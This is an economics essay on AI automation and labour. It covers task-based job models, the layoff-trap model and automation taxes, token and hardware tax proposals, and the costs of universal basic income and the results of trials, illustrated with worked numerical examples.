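The effect may be small partly because a job usually consists of many tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) expresses this as a formula. Suppose every job has ten core tasks, randomly selected from all tasks, and the employer needs a person unless machines can do all ten. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, then a share 1 − β^10 of jobs still needs a person.

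| Share of tasks that machines do | Ten-task jobs that still need a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |

With these numbers, employment hardly changes until automation is far advanced, and then it falls quickly. Real jobs would probably disappear sooner, because the tasks in a job tend to resemble each other, and AI that can do one can often do the rest. Employers can also merge several half-automated jobs into one, and SIEPR reports that personnel managers already see this happening. But even with these corrections, the small effects of 2026 are a poor guide to the effects of more capable AI.

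### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, 28% of that month's total and more than 16 times the number in October. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

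These numbers are weak evidence of what AI is doing to jobs. Employers supply the reasons for the cuts themselves, and a company looks better if it says it is modernising than if it admits it hired too many people. SIEPR's review suggests that some of these firms are undoing the hiring they did during the pandemic, and that others want to free up cash to invest in AI. The second group has in a sense cut jobs because of AI, but AI has not taken over the work of the people dismissed.

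The count is also of planned cuts, some of which stretch over years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, more than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790. This plan probably explains much of the jump in November.

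Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than the year before, even though the number attributed to AI more than doubled. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs.

The count could also miss real effects, because an employer who stops hiring graduates has no job cuts to announce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that most of the change comes from reduced hiring.

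### Three cases for the labour share

Data from 2026 can't show what would happen if AI learned to do nearly everything, so economists use models for that. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare three degrees of automation with a single production function:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output. K is physical capital, which includes robots and the computers that AI runs on as well as ordinary machines and buildings. H is human cognitive work, and AI is the software. The function G combines H and AI into a total amount of thinking, S, and F combines S with K to produce Y. Production requires both machines and instructions for them, so K and S are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

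Human work and AI may or may not be complements. Growiec and colleagues give this example of G:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is a fixed weight on human work (unrelated to the β in Edhan and Hellman's formula), and ω (omega) measures how easily AI can replace people. The work requires both AI and people if ω is negative, but AI can do it alone if ω is between 0 and 1. People's share of the pay for thinking is βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω). The table gives this share for a β of one half, as the amount of AI grows and human work stays the same.

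| Units of AI per unit of human work | People's part if ω = −1 | People's part if ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1% |

Growth in AI can raise or lower wages, depending on whether production still needs people, because the scarcest necessary input earns the most. In a kitchen with one cook and a hundred ovens, the cook is worth a great deal and another oven is worth almost nothing. If the ovens can cook by themselves, the owner no longer needs to pay a cook.

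When AI is only a tool, ω is negative. AI becomes plentiful and earns a shrinking share of income, while people remain scarce. Physical capital keeps a stable share because its owners add to it about as fast as the total amount of thinking grows. The labour share therefore settles at a steady level, much as it was before AI.

With partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, and workers move to the ones that still need a person. The automated tasks become so cheap that most spending goes on the tasks machines can't do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that live music gets more expensive compared with factory goods because a string quartet always needs four players. Labour ends up with the same stable share of income as when AI is a tool, but this may take a long time, and inequality rises before it falls again.

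Transformative AI can do every essential task, so human labour is no longer scarce and its share of income tends to zero. The owners of AI software may receive a much larger share for a while, but they can copy the software until it fills every available computer, so it stops being scarce too. Computers and robots are then the scarce inputs, and the share of income going to physical capital tends to 100%.

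| Long-run share of income | Physical capital | Labour | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | stable | stable | tends to 0 |
| Partial automation | stable | stable | tends to 0 |
| Transformative AI | tends to 100% | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |

Reinstatement doesn't rescue labour from transformative AI, because AI would do the new tasks as well.

Labour's share of income depends on whether any essential task remains that only people can do. In this model, labour still receives a stable share in the long run if machines do 99% of the essential tasks, but almost nothing if they do all of them. If people insist on human nurses, judges or footballers, however good the machines are, some human work stays essential and labour may keep a share.

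Workers can suffer a lot of hardship even when the labour share is stable. If AI can do a worker's whole job, that worker will earn no more than the AI costs, and may not be able to move to the work that still needs people. The model covers only cognitive work. Growiec and colleagues expect that manual workers may do better for a time, because robots could take longer to arrive than software.

The three cases fit Korinek's view that the outcome depends on how far automation goes. Only transformative AI meets the labour condition, and a person's income then depends on owning capital, unless somebody redistributes it.

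### Who owns the capital

Work is spread fairly evenly, since everybody has one brain. People can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children, so it is spread much less evenly. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues quote US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

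In a hypothetical economy of ten households, all earn the same wage, but one household, the main owner, has 70% of the capital, and the other nine split the rest equally. At first output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so each household earns 6 in wages. Capital income is 40, of which the main owner gets 28 and each of the others about 1.3. Automation then doubles output to 200 and cuts the labour share to 10%. Each household's wage falls to 2, and capital income rises to 180, of which the main owner gets 126 and each of the others 6.

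| | Before automation | After automation | After, with a 30% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wage of each household | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Income of each of the nine | 7.3 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Income of the owner | 34 | 128 | 95.6 |

Output has doubled, but each of the nine households has only 9% more income. Their combined share of all income has fallen from 66% to 36%.

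In the last column, the government taxes capital income at 30%, which raises 54, and pays 5.4 to every household, including the owner's. Each of the nine other households then has 11.6, almost 60% more than before automation. The owner still has nearly three times as much as at the start. This assumes that the tax doesn't reduce output or drive capital abroad.

Without the tax, the nine households gain only because they own a fair amount of capital. If they owned less than about 26% of it between them, automation would leave them poorer than before, even though output had doubled.

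| Owner's share of capital | Gini of capital | Each of the nine, before | Each of the nine, after | After, with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |

The original example, in the top row, is optimistic about how evenly capital is owned. When the owner has 85% of the capital, the Gini coefficient is the same as for American wealth, and the nine households lose a quarter of their income. When the owner has all of it, the Gini is about the same as for American shares, and the households lose two thirds of their income. In every row, the same tax leaves them better off than they were before automation.

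### When automation pays for itself

Workers' savings pay for part of automation, because banks and pension funds lend the money workers save from their wages to firms or buy shares with it. Automation that reduces wages also reduces these savings, so very fast automation could run short of finance. Edhan and Hellman ask when an economy reaches "automation breakaway", which they define as the point at which saving out of the income from machines is enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings.

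They treat AI and robots as "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but which people can buy, own and build more of, like capital. The condition for breakaway is then a subtraction:

B = (saving out of income from capital and artificial labour) − (investment needed to maintain the machines and automate further)

The economy has reached breakaway when B is zero or more.

Suppose the ten households save 30% of their capital income and 10% of their wages. Before automation, they save 12 from capital income and 6 from wages. If it costs 15 a year to maintain the machines and keep automating, B is −3, and half of the savings from wages must also go towards automation. After automation, they save 54 from capital income and 2 from wages. Even if the cost has risen to 40, B is 14, and automation can be funded without any savings from wages.

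Breakaway is a financial condition, so an economy could reach it while people still do many of the tasks. It may also be temporary, since it lasts only if saving out of capital income keeps up with the rising cost of automating further.

Automation can bring breakaway closer even when it reduces output. Suppose a round of automation with poor machines cuts output from 100 to 98 and the labour share from 60% to 50%. Capital income rises from 40 to 49, and saving from that income rises from 12 to 14.7. If saving rises by more than costs do, the economy has moved towards breakaway while getting poorer. Edhan and Hellman take the pace of automation as given, so their model doesn't explain why firms would automate in this way.

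In the model, breakaway can raise or lower total wages, depending on how readily firms swap people for artificial labour when their relative price changes, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If ordinary capital takes 40% of income, more artificial labour reduces total wages when the elasticity is above 2.5 and raises them when it is below.

Near full automation, total wages can also shrink towards nothing while the remaining jobs pay well, because the number of jobs falls too. Average pay per job could then be high even when hardly anybody has a job.

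Edhan and Hellman also find that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth using, because they expect wages to shrink.

The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how close any country is to breakaway. It classifies savings by the type of income they come from, regardless of who receives that income, so dividends that a worker's pension fund reinvests count as saving from capital.

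The result supports part of the emergence view. Automation need not stop when workers' savings run short, so markets might bring about the labour condition without a plan. But the result also suggests that workers would lose influence, because the owners of the machines would already need less of their labour and would no longer need their savings, though they might still need them as customers.

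### Falling prices, pensions and welfare states

Supporters of the emergence view can reply that people who own few machines will gain from automation through cheaper goods, pension funds that hold shares, and the welfare states that rich countries already have.

If automation raises output and lowers prices enough, workers can buy more even with a smaller share of that output. Edhan and Hellman cite a 2022 model by Ray and Mookherjee in which the labour share falls to zero while real wages (what wages can buy) rise without limit.

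Falling prices give the ten households no extra benefit, because the output of 200 already means twice as many goods. With a labour share of 10%, output would have to reach 600 before each household's wage bought as much as it did at the start. Growiec and colleagues expect growth to accelerate with transformative AI, so this is possible. But if the labour share keeps falling, output has to keep growing faster than the share falls.

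Prices also won't fall equally, because machines can't make more land where people want to live. Growiec and colleagues note that returns to land have risen significantly in recent decades. Natural resources as a whole still earn less than 5% of income, so landowners haven't yet taken much of the gains from technology. But a household that spends a third of its income on rent would gain less than the fall in goods prices suggests.

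Pension holdings work like the nine households' capital. Those households' wages fall by 4 each, but the income from their 30% of the capital rises by almost 4.7, so ownership alone keeps them from losing. This could be enough for people with large pension funds. But ownership of American shares is far more concentrated than ownership of capital in that example, and most pension schemes pay out only from a certain age. People also build up pensions from their wages, so a worker of 60 may already own enough to benefit from automation, while a worker of 20 whose wage has fallen by two thirds has little to save. Growiec and colleagues assume that ownership will stay as concentrated as it is unless policy changes it, for example through universal basic capital, which would give everybody a share of capital.

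Welfare states probably go furthest of the three, since they already pay pensions and benefits to people without a job. But they support the emergence view least, because governments created them deliberately. Most out-of-work benefits are for people between jobs, who have to look for work and whose payments often shrink or end after a time. Those rules make little sense if there are few jobs to find.

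The larger problem is how governments pay for these benefits. Growiec and colleagues warn that a tax system that relies heavily on labour may no longer reduce inequality under mass automation, and that capital is harder to tax because its owners can move it abroad. Suppose a government taxes the wages of the ten households at 30% and their capital income at 10%. Before automation, it collects 18 from wages and 4 from capital, or 22% of output. After automation, it collects 6 from wages and 18 from capital, or only 12% of output. To collect 22% again, it would have to raise the tax rate on capital income from 10% to about 21%.

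## Why competing firms may automate too much, and what a tax would change

The owners of machines may no longer need workers' labour or savings, but they still need customers, and most customers live on wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a firm that replaces people with AI keeps the whole cost saving, but the sales lost when its former workers spend less are spread across all firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, even if all of them foresee this.

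### How a firm decides

In the model, N identical firms sell to the same customers and share the revenue equally. Each firm has many positions, and in each position either a person or AI does one task. The firm chooses α (alpha), the share of its tasks to automate. Besides N, the choice depends on three quantities:

- The saving per task, s, is the wage minus the cost of the AI: s = w − c.
- The lost demand per task, ℓ, is the spending that disappears from the sector when AI replaces a worker: ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. Here λ (lambda) is the share of income that workers spend in the sector, and η (eta) is the share of lost wages that they get back through new jobs or benefits.
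- The friction, k, measures how quickly automation gets harder. Firms start with the easiest tasks, and a firm that has already automated a share α pays kα to fit AI to the next one.

When a firm automates one more task, it saves s and pays kα. The sector loses ℓ in spending, but the firm bears only its share, ℓ/N. It keeps automating until s − ℓ/N = kα, so it chooses α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost demand and choose α = (s − ℓ)/k. This is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k lower than the α they choose when deciding separately.

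Suppose the wage is 100, AI costs 30 per task, k is 100, and there are ten firms. Suppose also that workers spend half their income in the sector and that those who lose their jobs get back 30% of their wages. Then s = 100 − 30 = 70 and ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. Each firm automates (s − ℓ/10)/k = (70 − 3.5)/100 = 66.5% of its tasks. If all firms automate the same share α, each gains sα − ℓα − kα²/2 per position, so the best share for them jointly is (s − ℓ)/k = (70 − 35)/100 = 35%.

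| | Tasks automated | Firm's gain per position | Workers' income per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the firms jointly | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| Each firm decides alone | 66.5% | 1.2 | 53.5 |

Competition costs the firms four fifths of their possible gain and workers a further 22 in income. The joint optimum is best only for the owners, since workers would earn most with no automation at all.

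More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of demand itself. Two firms would automate 52.5% each, and each firm's share would approach 70% as the number of firms grew very large.

In this example, firms still gain a little compared with no automation, but they can lose if AI saves less. Suppose AI costs 80 per task instead of 30 and there is no friction. Each automated task then saves 20, which is less than the 35 in lost demand. The table shows what one firm gains or loses per position.

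| | The other nine don't automate | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm doesn't automate | 0 | −31.5 |
| The firm automates | +16.5 | −15 |

A firm is 16.5 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. So all ten automate, and each loses 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

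### A tax on each automated task

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others. Here the harm is the part of the lost demand that falls on rival firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 31.5 per automated task. The tax reduces a firm's saving per task from 70 to 38.5, so the firm automates (38.5 − 3.5)/100 = 35% of its tasks, which is the joint optimum.

The tax raises about 11 per position, and whether firms would support it depends on who gets the money. If the government keeps it, each firm ends up 4.9 worse off than with no automation, so firms would oppose the tax even though it corrects their own mistake. If the government returns it to them in equal lump sums, each firm gains the full 6.1, but the workers who lost their jobs get nothing.

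Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the tax revenue on the displaced workers, through wage insurance or retraining. If each worker receives the tax paid on their old task, they recover more of their wages and spend more, so less demand is lost and the tax can be lower. The model's formulas then give a tax of about 21.7. Firms automate 46% of tasks and gain 0.6 per position, and workers' income is about 78. Compared with no tax, this halves the owners' small gain and leaves workers with much more income.

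The tax rate needn't be exact. A tax at half the correct rate would recover three quarters of the firms' loss, because the first reductions in excess automation bring the largest gains. Deciding what counts as an automated task would be harder. A tax office can inspect payrolls and AI purchases, but when a firm grows without hiring, there is no identifiable worker it has replaced.

### Why a basic income or a profit tax doesn't close the gap

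In the model, a UBI paid from general revenue adds the same amount to spending regardless of how much firms automate. If that spending brings a firm 20 more per position, the firm gets the 20 whether it automates nothing or everything, so it still chooses to automate 66.5%. A UBI would still raise the minimum standard of living, cushion profits and allow time for other policies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call it a complement to the automation tax, and warn against treating their result as a judgment on every kind of UBI.

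A tax on profits also doesn't change how much a firm chooses to automate. A 50% tax halves both the savings and the losses from automating, so the most profitable choice stays the same. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to fund an automation dividend without slowing automation.

Profit sharing changes how much firms choose to automate, because workers spend some of the profits they receive, but the effect is small. Even if firms had to give workers all their profits, they would still automate 63.6% of tasks in the example. No firm would voluntarily share profits to raise demand, since its sales would rise by only 5% of the amount it gave away.

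Scott Santens, an American campaigner for basic income, disputes the result on UBI. In *Economists Just “Proved” UBI Can’t Stop AI Layoffs* (June 2026), he argues that the model assumes its conclusion by treating UBI as a constant. He thinks a UBI also raises η, because people with a secure income can afford to retrain, wait for a better job or start a business. They might also pay more for things made by humans.

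Santens is right that the model rules these effects out by assumption. But η measures how much of a lost wage comes back, and the UBI payment itself replaces none of that wage because people with jobs receive it too. The indirect effects could raise or lower η, because someone who can afford to wait for a good job may also go longer without one. A UBI could widen the gap if it replaced benefits for people who lose their jobs. If those benefits made up the whole 30% in the example, removing them would raise the lost demand from 35 to 50. Firms would then automate 65%, against a joint optimum of 20%.

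By September, Santens had accepted the automation tax but still disputed the finding on UBI (*A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, 2026). He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers they replace. The four-day week fits the model well because workers on full pay keep spending. Lower prices help the firm's customers but don't replace lost wages.

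### What happens when the assumptions change

The gap depends most on how much of their lost income workers recover. If they recover all of it, ℓ is zero and there is no gap. If new jobs pay better than the old ones, firms automate too little, because each captures only a tenth of the extra spending it creates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. But demand depends on the income of all workers. If a laid-off clerk never earns as much again but somebody else gets a good new job, total spending may hold up. New tasks kept pace with displacement in the United States for four decades after 1947.

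Chen (2026) models a spiral in which layoffs reduce demand, which pushes firms to automate further. Whether the spiral dies out or accelerates depends on how fast AI improves, firms adopt it and new work appears.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. The financial website Finviz quotes a common objection to another forecast of an AI slump, that income from production "must accrue to someone, who is likely to spend it". If owners spend half their profits in the sector, the model still gives 63.6% against 35%, so the gap looks almost as large as before. But in this example the owners spend 35 of every 70 saved, exactly what the former worker stops spending. The remaining gap comes from the cost of fitting AI to the firm, which the model treats as money nobody in the sector earns. If the engineers who received that money also spent half of it in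 the sector, the gap would close.

The trap therefore arises only if income moves to people who spend less of it. That is plausible because rich people save more, but savings can also pay for new buildings and machines, which somebody has to make.

Falling prices are a more awkward problem for the model. ITIF's *UBI* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours rapid automation, argues that if AI did all the work, a car might cost $50 and a haircut 10 cents, and people could live well on 10 or 20 hours of work a year. They would still need someone to hire them for those hours. The basic model does include falling prices. In it, AI produces as much per task as a person, so weaker demand means the same goods sell for less.

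Suppose customers from outside the sector spend 60 per position and workers spend 50. When firms automate 66.5% of tasks, revenue falls from 110 to 86.7, and the goods become 21% cheaper. Workers' income falls by 47%, but the amount of these goods they can buy falls by only 32%. The outside customers can buy 27% more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this outcome a pure loss that harms both workers and owners, but they leave the outside customers out of their measure of welfare. They acknowledge that measuring welfare in money understates what people gain when better AI makes goods cheaper.

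Lower wages would also weaken the incentive to automate. If the wage fell from 100 to 60, firms would automate about 28% of tasks, when 9% would be best for them jointly. The gap would narrow only because the people who still have jobs would earn much less.

The model has no central bank, which could respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. If a central bank always restored total spending to its old level, automation would no longer reduce demand and the gap would close. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada paper, finds that automation causes unemployment in the short run unless monetary policy responds. But a central bank can't aim a rate cut at the industries where AI has replaced people, so the cut also stimulates industries that don't need help. Restoring total spending also doesn't give an income to the people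 who lost theirs.

Foreign competition is more of a problem for the tax than for the argument that competing firms may automate too much. With a tax of 31.5, an automated task costs a domestic firm 61.5 and a foreign rival 30, before integration costs. Firms might therefore move the automated work abroad. A country could apply the same tax to imports, as some carbon tax proposals do, but it would have to find out how much foreign producers had automated.

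### Automating too fast is different from never ending work

Firms in this model automate even when they decide together, and they automate more as AI gets cheaper. If AI cost nothing and the friction fell to 50, firms would automate everything whether they decided alone or together, and the tax would no longer slow automation. It would still raise 31.5 per position, less than a third of the old wage.

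The model suggests that markets may meet the labour condition for a post-work economy too quickly, while most people still depend on wages. That weakens the emergence view's claim that nobody needs to plan the transition. The tax is a questionable tool for people who want a post-work economy soon, because it works by keeping people in jobs. Santens wants automation to go as fast as is safe and would use the tax to pay for a dividend.

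There is also no good evidence that firms are already caught in the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They expect its clearest sign to be falling profits during mass layoffs. It is too early to look for that sign, since AI's effect on total employment was still hard to detect in 2026.

### Robot taxes as a temporary measure

Other economists have found reasons to tax automation that don't depend on lost demand. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a robot tax, by making robots more expensive, can support the wages of workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to change occupation. Younger people can choose their occupations knowing that robots are coming, so the best tax falls to zero once those older workers have retired.

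Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a related result in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). Because new technology has winners and losers, and a government can't fully compensate the losers through income tax, a tax on the technology can be worthwhile. But that tax may need to get smaller as automation advances, even while inequality grows.

The case for a temporary tax is fairly strong because the two papers and the layoff trap provide different reasons for it, but neither paper supports a permanent tax to preserve jobs.

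### The American token tax bill

In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) with two colleagues. It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI companies use to measure and price what their models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 1 September 2026) reports that companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was more. These rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5%, and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the revenue option is meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

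At its starting rates, the tax would hardly slow automation. If AI companies passed all of a 3% tax on to their customers, an automated task in the example would cost 0.9 more, while closing the gap would take an increase of 31.5. Firms would automate 65.6% of tasks instead of 66.5%. The tax would also make AI more expensive for firms that use it to help their staff. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the firm using the model would pay the tax, and only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

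The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The bill therefore aims for full employment and would not give anyone an income without a job. The House referred it to two committees, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

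Bill Gates also wants taxes on tokens and robots. He argues that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", because employers pay taxes on wages that they don't pay on software. The bill's sponsors make the same argument. Cutting payroll taxes would also remove the bias.

### Taxing AI services or taxing hardware

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options, including taxes on data centres, chips and robots. The options differ in who pays and in how long they would keep raising money. (Ramzanali has endorsed Casar's bill.)

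| Tax on… | Who pays | Effect on a firm's choice to automate | Revenue if AI becomes transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| each automated task | employers | direct | hard to collect once there are few human jobs to compare with |
| tokens or AI services | mostly AI companies | through the price of AI | shrinks as a share of the economy |
| chips and computing power | data centre operators, chip importers | through the price of AI | grows with the economy |
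| profits | profitable firms | none in the layoff trap model | grows with the economy |

The policies in the third and fourth rows keep their revenue because hardware, unlike software, stays scarce under transformative AI. A token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because so few people own AI companies, but Growiec and colleagues find that in the long run it is the least effective of the policies they compare.

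Suppose national income is 100, of which AI software earns 20 and hardware 30. A 10% tax on that income would raise 2 from software or 3 from hardware. National income then grows to 1,000, but software earns only 10 of it and hardware earns 900. The same tax would now raise 1 from software or 90 from hardware.

This finding applies to what the software itself earns. The price of a token also covers the chips and electricity used to produce it, so a tax on AI companies' sales would capture some of the income from hardware. The bigger gap in a token tax may be companies that run their own AI on their own computers, since they sell no tokens.

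Electricity is easier to measure than tokens or automated tasks. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, to charge larger data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a tax on 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The revenue would be about $5 a year per American, so a tax meant to support people without jobs would need a much higher rate.

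Governments could also charge for hardware before anyone builds it. Growiec and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, for countries to cap the production of robots and computing power and auction permits to companies. Companies would find it harder to avoid paying, since they would need a permit to build. The cap would also limit the pace of automation directly, while a tax does so only through prices.

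A country that taxes hardware when others don't may drive data centres abroad. A consumption tax avoids much of that problem, because people pay it where they buy things, and it doesn't penalise investment. But poorer people spend more of their income, so the tax takes a larger share of it unless the government returns the money. Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that consumption taxes could be the main tax while the labour share is falling. They expect governments to need taxes on capital later, if AI systems use much of what the economy produces for purposes other than human consumption.

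## Universal basic income: how it works, what it costs and what the trials found

A UBI is the simplest way to hand out the money from taxes on automation, because the government pays everybody the same amount whatever else they earn. No country has a permanent UBI, as Growiec and colleagues note. But governments and charities have tested parts of the idea since 1968, mainly to find out whether people who get the money stop working.

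### Payment, tax and break-even income

Suppose an economy has five adults who earn $300,000 a year between them. The government pays each of them $12,000 a year and funds the payments with a flat 20% tax on all other income.

| Income | Basic income | Tax at 20% | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
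| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| $180,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 | −$24,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, the total the government pays out. Of that, $36,000 goes back to the people who paid it. The net cost is the remaining $24,000, which moves from people who lose money under the scheme to people who gain.

The break-even income is the income at which a person's tax equals the payment. It is the payment divided by the tax rate, here $12,000 / 0.20 = $60,000. When a flat tax on all income covers the whole cost, the break-even income equals the average income.

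A negative income tax can leave everyone with the same income as a UBI would. The government sets a guarantee, here $12,000, and reduces it by 20 cents for every dollar a person earns. Someone earning $20,000 gets a cheque for $8,000, whereas under the UBI they would get $12,000 and pay $4,000 in tax. The government would record spending of $24,000 under the negative income tax and $60,000 under the UBI, though each of the five people ends up with the same income either way. Comparing the gross cost of a UBI with the cost of a means-tested benefit is therefore misleading.

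Supporters of UBI are right to point this out, but a low net cost doesn't lower the tax rate. All five people still lose 20 cents of every extra dollar they earn, and that is what affects their decision to work.

A government could cut the net cost by withdrawing the payment faster as incomes rise. At a rate of 50%, the break-even income falls to $24,000 and the net cost to $14,000, but the poorest workers lose half of what they earn. A lower rate gives them more reason to work, but it also extends the scheme to better-off people, who then have less reason to work. In *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, Munnell describes this as a conflict between the work incentives of recipients and those of the population as a whole.

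### A payment of $1,000 a month in the United States

The Census Bureau put the number of American adults at about 267 million in 2024. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year gross. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, including about $2.7 trillion from the individual income tax. The payments would use about three fifths of federal revenue, which is more than the individual income tax raises.

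Americans report roughly $15 trillion of income a year on their tax returns, so a new flat tax of about 21% on all of it would cover the cost. An adult with an income of about $56,000 would break even, one with $30,000 would gain about $5,600 a year, and one with $70,000 would lose about $3,000. A single worker on $70,000 already pays about 30 cents of each extra dollar in federal income and payroll tax, and would pay 51 cents with the new tax on top of existing taxes.

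The government could lower the new tax by abolishing other benefits, but that would leave many people with less money. A pensioner who gets $2,000 a month from Social Security would lose half of that income if a $1,000 UBI replaced it.

Even at this price, the payment wouldn't let most people live without a job. The official poverty line in 2026 is about $16,000 a year for a person living alone, so $12,000 covers three quarters of it. Two adults who share a home would get $24,000, slightly more than their poverty line of about $21,600. A single parent with two children would get $12,000 against a line of about $27,300, unless the government also paid something for the children. The poverty line is itself a low standard for a decent life. Paying every adult $16,000 would cost about $4.3 trillion and require a new tax of about 28%.

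Growth could make a UBI much easier to fund. If taxable income doubled while the payment stayed at $16,000, the tax would fall from 28% to about 14%. This is a good argument for the emergence view, or at least for waiting. But Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggest linking it to total output or to capital. If the payment rises with average income, the tax stays at 28% however rich the country gets. Growth therefore lowers the tax only for as long as people accept a UBI that falls further behind average income.

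### What theory predicts for work

Economic theory predicts different effects on work for people on different incomes. The payment has an income effect, and the tax has a substitution effect, which reduces work because the tax lowers take-home pay for each hour worked.

Below the break-even income, people are richer than before and keep less of each extra dollar they earn, and both effects reduce work. At the break-even income, people are no richer than before, so only the tax affects how much they work. People above it are poorer, which gives them a reason to work more, but the tax still gives them a reason to work less.

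The prediction can reverse for people who already get means-tested benefits. If a benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, replacing it with a payment that doesn't shrink makes work more worthwhile. Supporters of UBI also argue that cash could help people pay for the childcare or car they need to take a job.

The effect of a basic income on wages is also uncertain. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) model job seekers who bargain with employers. In the model, a basic income can lead people to wait for better jobs or to accept worse-paid ones they enjoy more, and it can give either the worker or the employer a larger share of the gains from a job.

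Most recent trials hand out donated or public money and don't change participants' taxes, so they measure only the income effect. The older American experiments reduced the payment as people earned more, so they come closer to measuring both the income effect and the effect of keeping less of each extra dollar earned.

### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982, the US government ran four guaranteed-income experiments with about 8,700 families. Burtless compares them in *The Work Response*. The first covered couples in declining cities in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, another covered poor rural families in Iowa and North Carolina, and a third covered Black families in Gary, Indiana. The largest, in Seattle and Denver, had 4,800 families and the most generous payments. The guaranteed income ranged from half the poverty line to a third above it. For each extra dollar a family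 earned, the government usually cut the payment by 30 to 70 cents. Most families took part for three years.

On average, husbands worked 119 fewer hours a year than husbands in the control groups, a reduction of 7%. Wives worked 93 fewer hours and single mothers 133 fewer, both reductions of 17%. The percentage for wives is large partly because they already worked few paid hours. In Gary and Seattle–Denver, most of the reduction came from people spending longer between jobs, and those who stayed at work shortened their weeks only slightly.

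The loss of earnings was large compared with the money paid out. In Seattle and Denver, couples got about $2,700 a year more in payments than the control group (in 1985 dollars) but reported earning almost $1,800 less, so their total income was only about $900 higher.

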